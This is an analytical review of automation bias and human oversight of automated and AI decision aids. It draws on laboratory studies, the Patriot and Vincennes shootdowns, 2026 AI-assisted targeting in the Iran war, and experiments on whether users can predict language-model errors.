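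Effort and shared responsibility both lead to fewer checks, but the remedies differ. People who skip checks to save effort should check more when checking becomes easier, even if someone else shares the responsibility, while people who leave the job to the machine should check more when they alone have to answer for the result. Mosier, Skitka and Heers tested the second prediction with airline pilots and found that making them accountable did not significantly change their performance. Pilots who said they felt accountable did double-check the automation more often and make fewer errors, but this emerged only in a later analysis and may simply mean that careful pilots also tend to feel responsible. Shared responsibility has the weakest direct support of the explanations so far.

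### How complacency and automation bias fit together

Researchers long studied complacency and automation bias separately. To study complacency, they mostly had people monitor a system that acted on its own, and counted the failures they missed. To study automation bias, they gave people an aid that made recommendations, and counted wrong decisions. Parasuraman and Manzey argue that the two overlap and that attention is central to both.

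Their model starts with the operator's readiness to rely on the aid uncritically, which depends on the person and on how reliable and consistent the aid has been. Under a heavy workload, this readiness biases the operator's attention. The operator may not look at the underlying evidence, or may look at it without taking it in. Either lapse can lead to an omission error or a commission error. Usually, however, the aid is right and the lapse has no consequences, so the operator learns that not checking was harmless and becomes readier to rely on the aid uncritically. Noticing a failure makes the operator less ready to do so.

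The feedback loop explains why careful people can become careless without ever deciding to check less. Suppose a physician is rushed and skips the images for one unflagged scan, and nothing goes wrong. The physician then skips the images for another scan when less rushed, and after some months may skip them on quiet days too. Because the aid so rarely misses a bleed, the physician would learn from experience that this is risky only very late, if at all.

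In the model, an operator can also look at the right place and still miss the problem. If so, a record of which images a physician opened, or even of where the physician looked, would not prove that the physician really checked anything. But the model has so many interacting parts that it can fit almost any single result, so it is more useful for deciding what to measure than for predicting how often a given operator will err.

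### The tasks that automation leaves to people

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist who studied process control, argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that the problem begins with how designers divide up the work. Designers automate because they consider people unreliable, but they can automate only the tasks they know how to specify. People are left with the rest, which tends to include the hardest cases, and must also watch the automation and take over when it fails.

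Bainbridge thought that people have trouble both monitoring automation and taking over from it. Even highly motivated people can't keep their attention on a display for more than about half an hour when almost nothing happens on it. And if designers chose the computer because it decides faster than a person can, or from more information than a person can handle, a person can't check its decisions as it makes them. Operators have to take over when something unusual is wrong, which calls for more skill than the routine work did, yet the automation has removed the routine work that kept up their skills and their feel for the state of the system.

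Software engineers are familiar with the same pattern. *A Mature Role for Automation*, a post on the engineering blog Kitchen Soap, points out that leaving people only the difficult parts raises their mental load, and that the automated part then sets the pace. If software clears the easy head scans on its own, the physician reads one ambiguous scan after another, without the easy ones that used to provide a rest and a sense of what normal looks like.

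Endsley and Kiris tested part of this argument in 1995 by studying situation awareness, or knowing what is going on in a system, what it means and what is likely to happen next. They gave people a navigation task with help from an expert system, varied how much of the decision the system took over, and then made it fail. People who had been less involved in the decisions understood the situation less well and took longer to decide after it failed. Endsley and Kiris attributed this mainly to the shift from actively working out an answer to passively receiving one. On this account, even an attentive operator can be unprepared to take over.

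### Does more automation make failures worse?

If Bainbridge was right, increasing the degree of automation (DOA) should improve ordinary performance but make failures harder to handle. Human-factors researchers call this the lumberjack effect, after the saying that the higher the tree, the harder it falls. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues (2020) defend the effect in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*. They rely largely on a meta-analysis that three of them co-wrote in 2014, which covered 18 experiments.

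Most of the 18 experiments did not report how large their effects were, so the meta-analysis used rankings. Within each experiment, the researchers ranked the versions of the system from least to most automated, and ranked the results from worst to best. Versions whose results did not differ significantly got the same rank. Then they calculated a rank correlation, which is +1 if an outcome rises with every step of automation, −1 if it falls with every step, and 0 if there is no consistent direction. The averages were as follows:

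| Outcome as automation increases | Average rank correlation | Experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | +0.51 | 16 |
| Performance after the automation breaks down | −0.34 | 9 |
| Workload as people rated it | −0.24 | 12 |
| Situation awareness | −0.29 | 11 |

These figures measure how consistently an outcome moves in one direction, not how far it moves, so a correlation of −0.34 could come from a slight loss or a disastrous one.

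The pattern was stronger in experiments that compared automating analysis with automating the decision itself, which is the step from an image reader to a treatment recommender in the earlier table. In those experiments, the correlation was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a breakdown. The researchers suggest that people stay aware of the situation when they choose the action themselves. The −0.90 appears to rest on only two experiments, so the boundary may be less decisive than that number often makes it look.

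Jamieson and Skraaning (2018), in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, objected that the evidence came almost entirely from students doing simple tasks after a few hours of training. Only four of the 18 experiments had other participants, and only two of those clearly had people doing their own kind of work. One tested air traffic controllers and found no consistent effect on any outcome. The other found that airline pilots' routine performance improved with more automation, but it had no data on what happened after a breakdown. This is a serious gap, though the controllers' scores of zero are weaker evidence than they look, because the ranking method can give a zero when an experiment is too small to find a significant difference.

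Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, then tested licensed nuclear operating crews, who carried out realistic procedures in a full-scale simulator of their control room with different degrees of automation. Situation awareness increased with automation, the opposite of the prediction. They found no effect on workload or on how well the crews dealt with failures.

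Wickens and colleagues replied that this was not a proper test. Their most important objection was that the automation never failed. It guided crews through procedures, and the fault was in a valve in the plant. A more capable assistant that is working normally might well help a crew deal with a stuck valve. They also objected to the measure of situation awareness, which asked operators how important various readings were. An operator can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether it is open. The experiment also did not measure routine performance and may have had too few crews to detect a difference. The crews themselves reported more trouble with being out of the loop as automation increased.

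The first two objections are strong enough that the nuclear experiment doesn't refute the trade-off. The experiment is still relevant to safety, because noticing a stuck valve while the software works normally is part of the crew's job, and more automation did not detectably make them worse at it. But the objections don't show that the trade-off holds for professionals. That evidence is still missing, and Wickens and colleagues concede that whether the trade-off applies to real work is an open question. The existing evidence shows a fairly consistent tendency among novices in laboratories, and using it to predict how a trained crew or an experienced physician will respond is extrapolation.

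Limited evidence from pilots is consistent with the laboratory results. In *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human–machine system performance* (2014), pilots responded faster on a monitoring task when the computer found and identified the target but left the weapon release to them than when every step was automated. However, responding quickly on a monitoring task is different from coping with a failure.

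Even where the trade-off is real, it may be worth accepting. In the experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, the aid raised correct responses by about 13 percentage points on ordinary events and lowered them by about 52 points on the events where it failed. If students had behaved the same way at every error rate, the aid would have improved their total score as long as it failed on fewer than about one event in five. Most aids in real use fail far less often. But this calculation counts all events equally. If an aid's failures affect the patients with the most to lose, it must fail much less often to be worth using.

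## What do military cases and experiments show about operators' control?

An aid that almost never fails can still do great harm if its failures kill people. The best-documented military example is Patriot, the US Army's system for shooting down missiles and aircraft. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot crews fired on all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and none did any damage. Crews also shot down two allied aircraft, killing the three people aboard.

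Much of the public account comes from John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory who first worked on Patriot in the late 1970s. He warned the Army in 1992 against relying on the system's automatic mode, and after the shootdowns he led the Army's efforts to make operators more vigilant. He knows the system unusually well, but he has a stake in this account, since events bore out his warnings.

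### How Patriot came to fire automatically

Patriot needs an operator's authorisation to fire in semi-automatic mode, but in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, an American defence against nuclear missiles that was briefly in service in the 1970s. Once a person gave the go-ahead, Safeguard's computer ran the battle mostly by itself. That was reasonable for a system meant to stop warheads at the edge of space in a nuclear war, but Patriot works lower down, in crowded air where objects are much easier to confuse. Patriot's automatic mode also gave operators few points at which they could influence what the software did next.

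When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it instructed crews not to use automatic mode. Crews first used that mode in combat in 1991, against Iraqi Scuds, because ballistic missiles leave too little time for a person to take part in every step. There were anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft, but no crew shot one down, and according to Hawley the Army came home highly confident in the system. It then reduced the training and experience level of its crews. The feedback loop that makes individual operators careless seems to have affected the whole organisation. By 2003, according to Hawley (2007) in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, the culture of Patriot units emphasised "trusting the system without question".

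The 1991 war had given the Army a reason to doubt Patriot. *Machine Failing*, an article on how software contributes to military accidents, describes how a Patriot battery failed to intercept a Scud that hit a US barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 soldiers. A timing error made the system less precise the longer its computer ran without a restart. Technical specialists knew about the error and had written a correction, but they gave it low priority because they didn't expect crews to run the computer for so long. An operator who judged Patriot by its earlier interceptions would have had no reason to expect it to lose precision as it ran.

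### The Tornado

On 23 March 2003, a Patriot system classified a British Tornado fighter-bomber as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. Patriot units had no assigned role against aircraft in this war, but they could fire at such a missile in self-defence. The Patriot crew fired, killing both people aboard the Tornado.

The Patriot crew had about one minute to decide, according to the British inquiry quoted in *Machine Failing*, or less than ten seconds, according to Hawley's 2007 report. The two figures may measure different parts of the encounter, but either would have left the crew little time to investigate.

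In automation bias terms, this was a commission error, since the crew acted on a wrong label. But they also had little to check the label against. Friendly aircraft carry identification friend or foe equipment, which answers a coded radio challenge. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, found that this equipment performed very poorly in Iraq, as it had in many training exercises, and was puzzled that nobody had pushed through a proper fix. Patriot batteries also often couldn't use data from the radar planes and warships tracking the same sky, and some had poor connections even to their own battalion headquarters. A more sceptical crew would still have had a minute or less to decide, and would have had to rely largely on the system they doubted.

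By the definition used so far, the crew over-trusted the system, because their trust exceeded its reliability in that situation. Operational tests had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified what it tracked, but developers did not fully correct the problem, and operators' training did not include the warning. That training consisted largely of what an Army board of inquiry criticised as "rote drills". The crew did what the Army had taught them, so their over-trust reflects on the Army at least as much as on them.

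### The F-18

After the Tornado, commanders wanted a second look before any further launch. They left the batteries in automatic mode but had crews put the launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until someone returned a launcher to ready. In early April the following happened:

1. Radar interference created a false track, which the system reported as a ballistic missile. *Machine Failing* explains that when several Patriot radars close together followed the same aircraft, their pulses could produce such "ghost tracks".
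2. The tactical director at battalion headquarters gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready." He only wanted to be prepared to fire.
3. The batteries under his command were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired as soon as it was ready.
4. Near the expected target, the interceptor switched to its own seeker. There was no ballistic missile to find, but there was a US Navy F-18, and the interceptor destroyed it and killed the pilot.

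According to Hawley, the director either didn't know the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot under pressure. He had full authority over the launchers but did not foresee what his order would make them do. Distrusting the track might not have prevented the firing, because a careful officer who doubts a track may well prepare to fire while checking it. The standby rule was meant to increase people's control, but because of it, a routine act of preparation triggered the launch.

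The Defense Science Board and Hawley's 2007 report both say the system classified the F-18 as a missile. In Hawley's later account, the false track may have come from interference. If so, the system never labeled the aircraft a missile, and the launch crew may not have known that an F-18 was in danger. A board of inquiry nevertheless recommended a reprimand for the tactical director because it believed he had enough evidence to abort the interceptor after launch. Hawley considers this hindsight bias, the tendency to think an outcome was easier to foresee than it was.

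### Nine missiles among 41,000 flights

The war lasted about 30 days, and in that time coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties, while Patriot units engaged nine enemy ballistic missiles. With so many friendly flights and so few missiles, even a tiny error rate would have produced a noticeable share of false engagements. If *M* is the number of real missiles engaged, *N* the number of friendly sorties, and *f* the chance that a sortie leads to a false engagement, then

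expected share of false engagements ≈ *Nf* / (*M* + *Nf*)

With *M* = 9 and *N* = 41,000, the results are:

| False engagements per friendly sortie | Expected number | Share of all engagements |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 205,000 | 0.2 | 2% |
| 1 in 41,000 | 1 | 10% |
| 1 in 20,500 | 2 | 18% |
| 1 in 4,100 | 10 | 53% |

The third row matches the actual record of two false engagements out of eleven. A system with that error rate handles 99.995% of friendly flights correctly, yet almost a fifth of its engagements are mistakes. *Machine Failing* gives a higher figure, three out of twelve, because it adds an incident in which a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16 and the pilot destroyed the battery with a missile. Since Patriot did not hit the aircraft in that incident, two out of eleven is the better figure for its own mistakes.

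The number of sorties is only a rough measure of how many chances the system had to make an error. There were about 60 Patriot fire units, and several could watch the same aircraft, so the board counted the possible observations of friendly aircraft in the millions. If there were four million observations, two false engagements would mean one error per two million. The F-18 case only partly fits this calculation, because it involved a ghost track rather than a misclassified aircraft. The count also includes only the tracks that led to a launch, so if crews rejected other false tracks, the software was wrong more often than the table suggests.

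At a rate of one false engagement per 20,500 sorties, a trial of 1,000 ordinary flights would have a 95% chance of showing none. The Army's operational tests did reveal misclassifications, perhaps because tests present harder situations than ordinary flying.

How far a crew should trust the system also depends on how many missiles the enemy fires. In the eleven engagements in Iraq, nine targets were real and two were false, which gives odds of 4.5 to 1. If firing at a false track and failing to fire at a real one were equally bad, a crew would have done better than always firing only if it was more than 4.5 times as likely to reject a false track as a real one. If the enemy had fired 900 missiles, with the same software and the same number of friendly flights, the odds would have been 450 to 1, and a crew that hesitated would probably have done more harm than good. The Defense Science Board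 similarly said that Patriot's largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks but was a poor match for this war.

The two errors were not equally bad, because a missile with a chemical warhead, which the coalition feared, could kill many more people than an aircraft carries. If missing a missile were ten times as bad as shooting down an ally, the threshold in Iraq would rise from 4.5 to 45. This is a reason to fire quickly at ballistic missiles, but a weaker reason to fire at everything the system labelled as a threat. In nine of the ten engagements of supposed ballistic missiles, the missile was real, while the only supposed anti-radiation missile engaged was the Tornado. One case can't establish an error rate, but a crew that trusted both labels equally because the system was usually right lacked the functional specificity that Lee and See describe.

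### What the Army changed and what it left alone

The first response to the F-18 shootdown was to take the decision to fire away from Patriot crews. The Air Force barred them from firing, even in self-defence, without approval from its own controllers. This prevented further mistakes, but it also left Patriot largely unable to do its job, because a ballistic missile often arrives before anyone can get approval. Iraq happened to fire no more ballistic missiles at the areas Patriot was defending. Similar restrictions were still in force when Hawley wrote in 2017.

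Hawley credits the Army with several lasting improvements. It accepted that the system can be wrong, which he considers perhaps the most important change, and it added oversight of decisions to fire. Trainees began to practise situations like those of 2003 and to learn how to check why the system had classified a track as it did. This last change addresses the Tornado shootdown more directly than a general warning to be careful, because it gives operators a way to check a classification they doubt.

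But the Army did not substantially lengthen the training, and its personnel system still moved people on before they became really proficient. Hawley argues that operators need long practice with hard cases to learn when they can trust the system. His 2007 report describes an Army test of upgraded software and a new command post, where a larger team was meant to replace the two people who ran engagements from a van. Crews completed the scheduled training but did not reach the required performance. During the test, friendly-fire incidents and the conditions that lead to them were still far too frequent. Ten years later he reported that such incidents still occurred in tests, especially when events departed from the script.

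These tests are useful evidence because soldiers used the real system, but they don't isolate over-trust. The test unit was poorly trained, and the network sometimes dropped tracks or lost its connection. Operators would have struggled with those problems however much they trusted the software.

### Human control as a legal requirement

US air and missile defence systems must operate under "positive human control". Hawley says that nobody has clearly defined the phrase and that it has had little effect on how the Army builds or uses these systems. In his experience, officials consider the requirement met if there is a person at the console. He objects that a badly trained crew leaves the system fully automatic in practice. He has also come to doubt that any training can make people reliable supervisors of a system that acts almost entirely on its own.

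The Pentagon's general policy on autonomy in weapons, Directive 3000.09, was reissued in January 2023. It requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A person does not have to approve every shot, and what counts as appropriate can vary with the weapon and the circumstances. The directive also calls for realistic testing and for controls that trained operators can readily understand.

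That flexibility is reasonable, because a crew facing dozens of ballistic missiles at once can't examine each one. Hawley accepts that near-autonomous operation is sometimes necessary, and warns that operators can also under-trust the automation and interfere so much that they can't cope with the attack. But the F-18 case shows that a requirement for human judgement may achieve little if it covers only a person's authority to decide. The tactical director exercised judgement, and someone in every battery could carry out or question his order. A reviewer would have been more likely to spot the danger by asking what the system would do under the standby rule when a crew made a launcher ready.

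### The *Vincennes*

On 3 July 1988 another American crew made a fatal mistake about an aircraft, although their computer had the right information. The cruiser USS *Vincennes* was in Iranian waters in the Strait of Hormuz, investigating reports that speedboats were attacking merchant ships. Its Aegis system could track and classify aircraft and match weapons to targets. The crew mistook Iran Air Flight 655 for an Iranian F-14 fighter and fired two missiles, killing all 290 people on board. They had decided to fire four minutes after the airliner appeared on the radar.

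The official investigation found that Aegis had supplied accurate data. The data showed the airliner climbing, as a commercial flight would after take-off, but the crew reported that it was descending towards the ship. The Navy and Congress attributed this to "scenario fulfilment", in which people under stress disregard evidence that doesn't fit what they expect. On this account, the crew should have relied more on the system, and training them to distrust automation might have made things worse.

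Later researchers blamed the displays more than the crew's expectations. Aegis showed an aircraft's altitude but not whether the aircraft was climbing or descending. Operators had to work that out during a battle by comparing readings taken at different times, either in their heads or on a scratch pad. Matt Jaffe, an engineer who had served on warships with earlier versions of the system, had argued in the 1970s for adding an indicator of altitude change, and remembers screaming at his boss about it.

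The system may also have changed the airliner's track number without alerting the crew. According to a reconstruction by Kristen Ann Dotterway, a Navy captain, Aegis moved the airliner from track 4474 to track 4131, a number that another ship had assigned to it. Moments later, 4474 referred to a US Navy aircraft coming in to land on a carrier. If the crew then asked about 4474, they would have received correct figures for the Navy aircraft, which would have been descending. A simpler possibility is that someone read the falling distance to the airliner as its altitude.

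The *Vincennes* crew misunderstood accurate data, but that doesn't mean the machine played no part. The case is still a useful contrast with Patriot. In the Tornado case, Patriot gave its crew a wrong answer, whereas the *Vincennes* crew had to work out the right answer from numbers that were hard to interpret. A low opinion of the aid would better protect an operator in the first situation but not in the second.

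Crews on both systems had also practised under conditions that were too predictable. Government auditors who examined Aegis before the shootdown found that crews in sea tests could work out roughly where the threats would come from, when they would appear and what type they would be. Commanders could learn little from good results in such tests about how the same crews would handle an unexpected airliner.

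Investigators tend to look for mistakes near the moment of firing. *Machine Failing* notes that the 153-page official report on the *Vincennes* has more than 70 references to the captain and none to RCA, the company that developed Aegis. It attributes both the *Vincennes* and the Patriot accidents largely to the way the Pentagon buys software. Contractors write a specification, build the system over years and let users try it properly only at the end, when it is too late to redesign it. This process explains why the identification problems and the missing altitude indicator persisted despite complaints. It explains the F-18 accident less fully, because commanders in the field came up with the standby rule.

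### Experiments on military decisions

Accidents can't show how often operators follow bad advice, because investigators rarely study cases where a crew rejected a false alarm. One exception is the 1983 case of Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer who decided not to alert his superiors when a computerised warning system reported an American missile launch. He was right that the report was false. But one famous success and a few famous disasters aren't enough to estimate a rate. Experiments can at least control how often the aid is wrong.

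Mary Cummings, an engineer and former Navy pilot, studied the task of redirecting Tomahawk cruise missiles in flight when a new and urgent target appears. In *Automation Bias in Intelligent Time Critical Decision Support Systems* (2004), she found evidence of automation bias when the software recommended a single course of action, even though the person still made the final choice. This fits laboratory studies of the degree of automation, in which breakdowns did the most harm when the machine also chose the response.

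In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn report a much larger experiment. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft, offered them advice attributed to either a person or an AI system, and let them change their answers. People with the least knowledge and experience of AI were slightly inclined to avoid the AI's advice. Those who knew a little were the most prone to automation bias, which levelled off among people who knew the most. Task difficulty, participants' confidence in their own ability and the adviser's stated confidence also made a difference.

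Horowitz and Kahn's experiment is better evidence about how people differ in their first reaction to AI advice than about how a trained crew would behave. The participants were members of the public, with no commander, no incoming missile and no one's life at stake. Horowitz and Kahn also measured general familiarity with AI, which a soldier could have without knowing how Patriot tells an aircraft from a missile. The Patriot crews of 2003 knew enough to operate the system but not enough to know when it failed, but that isn't sufficient reason to place them in the experiment's middle group.

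### The 2026 war with Iran

Patriot crews supervised a system that could launch a weapon within seconds. In the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026, AI also helped staff choose targets. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, reports that US and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with the help of the Maven Smart System, Palantir's software for intelligence and command. After a month, the total was 13,000.

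A thousand targets a day is one every 86 seconds. If one person needed an hour to review each target properly, the first day's list would take 1,000 hours, or about 42 people working around the clock. That is possible for a large military, and planners can review many targets before a war starts, so the pace of the strikes alone doesn't prove that the reviews were superficial. Former officials told O'Connor that the AI systems had largely done what they were programmed to do, and that the people using them might be unable to keep up. Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reports that witnesses raised a similar concern before Congress in September, saying that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions made with AI.

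On the first day of the war, a US missile hit a primary school in Minab, Iran. Turse (2026), in *Pentagon Report*, put the death toll at 175 or more and attributed the strike to a US "targeting error". Other reports give somewhat lower figures but agree that most of the victims were children. Four months later, the US government had still not directly accepted blame, and President Trump said he had seen nothing to make him believe the United States was responsible (Frankel, 2026, *A US missile killed Iranian schoolchildren four months ago*). The Pentagon began an investigation in March and interviewed service members involved in the strike, but an intelligence review was delayed and results remained unpublished, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*.

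The most detailed explanation so far is that the targeting data was old. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* summarises a Los Angeles Times report on the investigators' findings. The US military had once classified the building as part of an Iranian naval facility. In 2019 an intelligence analyst noticed that the site had changed and recorded this in a digital tool, but the tool was not connected to the official database the military uses to develop targets. People reviewed the building several times afterwards, but nobody updated its entry. The New York Times reported that the imagery was seven years old.

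None of this establishes that over-trust in AI caused the strike. Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, notes that Maven's role at Minab was still in question in October. Even if the software did propose the school as a target, a reviewer who compared its proposal with the official database would have found that they matched, because both relied on the same outdated entry. To catch the error, the reviewer would have needed a separate source, either the analyst's note or a recent picture. Outdated records were also a danger before AI. In Syria in the mid-2010s, some of the US military's target data was 10 or 20 years old.

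Over-trust may still have contributed, because staff who thought the software had already done the checking might have seen less need to order new images. To support this, investigators would have to show that Maven recommended the building, that staff had the time and means to verify it, and that they would have looked harder at the same target if a person had proposed it. It would also help to know whether anyone carried out target vetting, an optional check of the intelligence behind a target. The Decoder reports that this is unclear, though a former senior official said it would be unthinkable to skip vetting on the first day of a campaign. Palantir has since changed Maven to review the underlying intelligence again before making a recommendation. This could catch some outdated entries, but it could also give staff another reason to assume that the checking has already been done.

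Keating sees a similar danger in Gaza, where *+972 Magazine* reported that Israeli personnel often served as a "rubber stamp" for Lavender, an AI system for identifying members of Hamas that was wrong in as many as 10% of cases. If the only aim were to classify as many people correctly as possible, a reviewer might do little better than approving every name, because the override threshold for an aid that is right 90% of the time is 9. But if wrongly attacking a civilian is even ten times as bad as letting a fighter go, the threshold falls to 0.9. A reviewer who rejected names at random would then do less harm than one who approved them all. How much checking is enough therefore depends on both the software's accuracy and how heavily the military weighs a civilian's death.

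The other case from the Iran war involved a chatbot. CNN's *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) describes an intelligence report, circulated through the US military in the spring, that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. American forces prepared to intercept the ship. According to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026), they abandoned the plan when officials found that the analyst had used a chatbot, which got the cargo wrong. One source said that the report "almost started a war". The account rests on four anonymous sources, and the ship's actual cargo is not publicly known.

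Keating calls this an apparent textbook example of automation bias, but acknowledges that CNN didn't report how the analyst used the chatbot. The analyst may have copied its answer without checking it, which would fit Keating's interpretation. But the analyst may instead have checked the answer against poor evidence, or added a warning that others removed as the analyst's report moved up the chain of command. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer, told Keating that bad intelligence officers failed to question their sources long before AI, though she thinks AI makes it easier to be confident and harder to see where the information came from.

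If Schneider is right, the problem extends to everyone who reads such a report. A commander reading a finished intelligence assessment may not know that part of it came from a chatbot, and so can't adjust their trust to the chatbot's reliability. In this case someone found the error before American forces boarded the ship, although military aircraft were already in the air. It would be at least as useful to learn how that person found the error as how the analyst missed it.

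## Can users predict when a decision aid will be wrong?

The officer whose order to ready the launchers led to the F-18 shootdown did not foresee that one would fire immediately. Aviation researchers use the term "automation surprises" for milder cases, in which the crew expects the automation to do one thing and it does another. Cockpits are a useful place to begin because flight computers follow fixed rules, so a pilot could in principle predict everything they do.

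### Surprises in the cockpit

Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, studied the flight management system of the Boeing 737-300, a computer that can fly the aircraft along a route the pilots have entered. Some of its many modes hold a single value, such as a heading, until the pilot changes it, while others fly a whole planned descent. The system also changes modes on its own, for instance when the aircraft reaches a target altitude or climbs too steeply to keep a safe speed.

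About two-thirds of the 135 pilots who answered a survey agreed that the automation still did things that surprised them, and 45% agreed that it had modes and features they didn't understand. The survey went to 887 pilots, and those with complaints may have been more likely to reply. Pilots often described being surprised after entering a lower cruising speed during the flight. The computer keeps the original descent speed on another page, so the aircraft speeds up at the start of the descent, when the pilots expect it to slow down.

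A mode error is an action that would be right in one mode but is wrong in the mode the system is in. Sarter and Woods give the example of an airliner that crashed at Bangalore in 1990. The pilot selected a lower altitude, apparently without realising that the aircraft was within 200 feet of the altitude selected earlier. Because the aircraft was that close, the selection also switched the system to a mode that let the engines idle and ignored the altitude limits already programmed. The crew discovered this ten seconds before impact, too late to recover.

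Sarter and Woods tested what pilots could foresee by having 20 of them fly an hour-long simulated trip from Los Angeles to San Francisco, one at a time. Fourteen had flown the 737-300 in service and averaged about 1,000 hours in automated cockpits. The other six were finishing their training on the plane. During quiet stretches, the experimenters asked them what the system would do next or how they would handle some event.

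| What the pilot had to foresee or know | Pilots who did |
|---|---|
| Both of the key mode indications during take-off | 5 of 20 |
| The full sequence of mode indications during take-off | 1 of 20 |
| The altitude at which the mode for abandoning a landing becomes available | 5 of 20 |
| How to abort a take-off at 40 knots with the automatic throttles on | 4 of 20 |
| All three ways of leaving the approach mode once it has locked on | 3 of 20 |

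The aborted take-off is the most worrying of these. Below 64 knots, the automatic throttles keep pushing the engines towards take-off power, so if a pilot pulls the levers back without disconnecting the system, the levers will move forward again. Sixteen pilots left out the disconnection. One of the four who included it thought it was standard procedure and didn't know what would happen without it.

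The same pilots handled routine work well, and fewer than six had trouble with any of the standard tasks. Experience in service made a major difference on only three of the tasks. One participant said afterwards, "I never knew that I did not know this." Sarter and Woods suggest that pilots rely on a few familiar modes and seldom meet the situations that would expose the gaps in their knowledge.

Sarter and Woods designed the flight around known trouble spots, so the table doesn't show how often pilots are surprised on ordinary flights. Describing a procedure in a trainer is also different from carrying it out on a runway. But the pilots were professionals, and they failed to predict a system that was working as its designers intended.

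### Predicting the output and predicting the error

In the basic test of predictability, a researcher shows the user a new case and asks them to predict either what the system will output or whether the output will be right. The researcher then runs the system and scores the prediction.

Researchers who study the first kind of prediction use the term simulatability, which *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) defines as how well a person can predict a model's outputs when given its explanations. In a common test, the person sees a question and the model's answer, then predicts the model's answer to an altered question.

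The apartment-price experiments showed that people can predict an aid's output and still not notice when it is wrong. Conversely, a physician who knows that the software does badly on newborns can expect errors there without being able to predict its output for any particular newborn. The pilots failed to predict the output of a flight computer that was working correctly, because they misunderstood it. For someone deciding whether to override advice, predicting errors matters more than predicting outputs.

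Overall accuracy does not show how well users predict an aid's errors. Suppose an aid is right in 90 of 100 cases. A user who always predicts that it will be right is correct 90% of the time but foresees none of the errors. A second user predicts 12 errors, 6 of them real. This user misses 4 errors and raises 6 false alarms, so they are also correct 90% of the time, even though they foresaw more than half of the errors. Researchers therefore need to report separately how many errors users foresee and how many false alarms they raise, just as *p* and *q* separate the two kinds of override.

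### Models that learn from data

People who use a learned model have no rulebook to study, so they have to generalise from the answers they have seen. By 2024 there was evidence that people do this poorly with language models. Vafa and colleagues found that after seeing a model perform on one task, people often failed to predict how it would do on another. Zhou and colleagues found that a model could get a question wrong even if people found it easy. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) attributes the difficulty to errors that are local and hard to foresee, since a small change in wording or formatting can turn a good answer into a bad one.

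Models have improved enormously since 2024, but in July 2026 their errors still didn't match what people find difficult. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) tested six leading models, all since replaced by newer ones, on visual tasks such as counting the regions that lines enclose in an image. Three people averaged 96.1%, while the best model, GPT-5.5, solved 9 of the 85 problems. Claude Fable 5, which was very strong at reasoning and programming, solved 3. A user who assumed from its programming ability that it could count enclosed regions would have been badly wrong, but would have learned not to ask after seeing it fail a few times. Strange errors like these are hard to predict at first, but people can learn to expect them if they are consistent.

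In an experiment with diagrams, Anthis and colleagues tested whether strange errors discourage people from using an AI tool. Participants first watched the tool attempt ten diagrams, and it failed on either the simplest or the most complex ones. They then bid for the chance to use it on new diagrams, with a reward of 50 cents for each success. The average bid was 23 cents among people who had seen it fail on simple diagrams and 25 cents among those who had seen it fail on complex ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Anthis and colleagues point out that people rely on calculators without hesitation, although a calculator's abilities are nothing like a person's.

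Participants' bids also reflected how well they expected the tool to work. If they expected it to succeed as often as it had in the demonstration, it would have made sense to bid 45 cents after seeing one failure in ten, and 25 cents after seeing five. On average, they bid 27 and 21 cents. Participants had to write their own instructions for the tool and may have doubted their skill at that, which could explain why they bid so little even after one failure. Still, their bids fell by only 6 cents, when the tool's record justified a fall of 20. The experiment doesn't show whether people learned which diagrams the tool would get wrong, because the reported averages combine bids on simple and complex ones.

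Two recent experiments tested people's predictions directly, one for outputs and one for errors. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, asked 28 volunteers to guess how GPT-4 would answer altered yes-or-no questions. Without any explanation, they guessed right 61.4% of the time, not far above chance. They were right 82% of the time when the change was slight, as from "Do all birds fly?" to "Do some birds fly?", but only 36% of the time when the new question reversed an assumption in the old one.

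Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, tested whether people can learn to predict an AI model's errors. Twenty participants looked at 20 exam questions and said which ones they would use the model to answer. They then read descriptions of the model's strengths and weaknesses and went through the same questions again. Eighteen of them got better at anticipating when the model would fail. An earlier study with the same descriptions had found no benefit, but it measured how many questions people and the model got right together, and someone who correctly expects the model to fail may still not know the answer.

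Results varied widely around that average, however. On questions about global facts, participants' accuracy at anticipating failure rose from 13% to 87%, but on moral scenarios it fell from 64% to 12%, apparently because people applied descriptions that didn't fit. The study had no control group that saw the questions twice without the teaching. The participants were mostly doctoral students in language technology and their friends, and the model was GPT-3.5, which is now very old. Still, the experiment shows that people can learn some error patterns when somebody has found them and written them down, and that a vague description can make their predictions worse.

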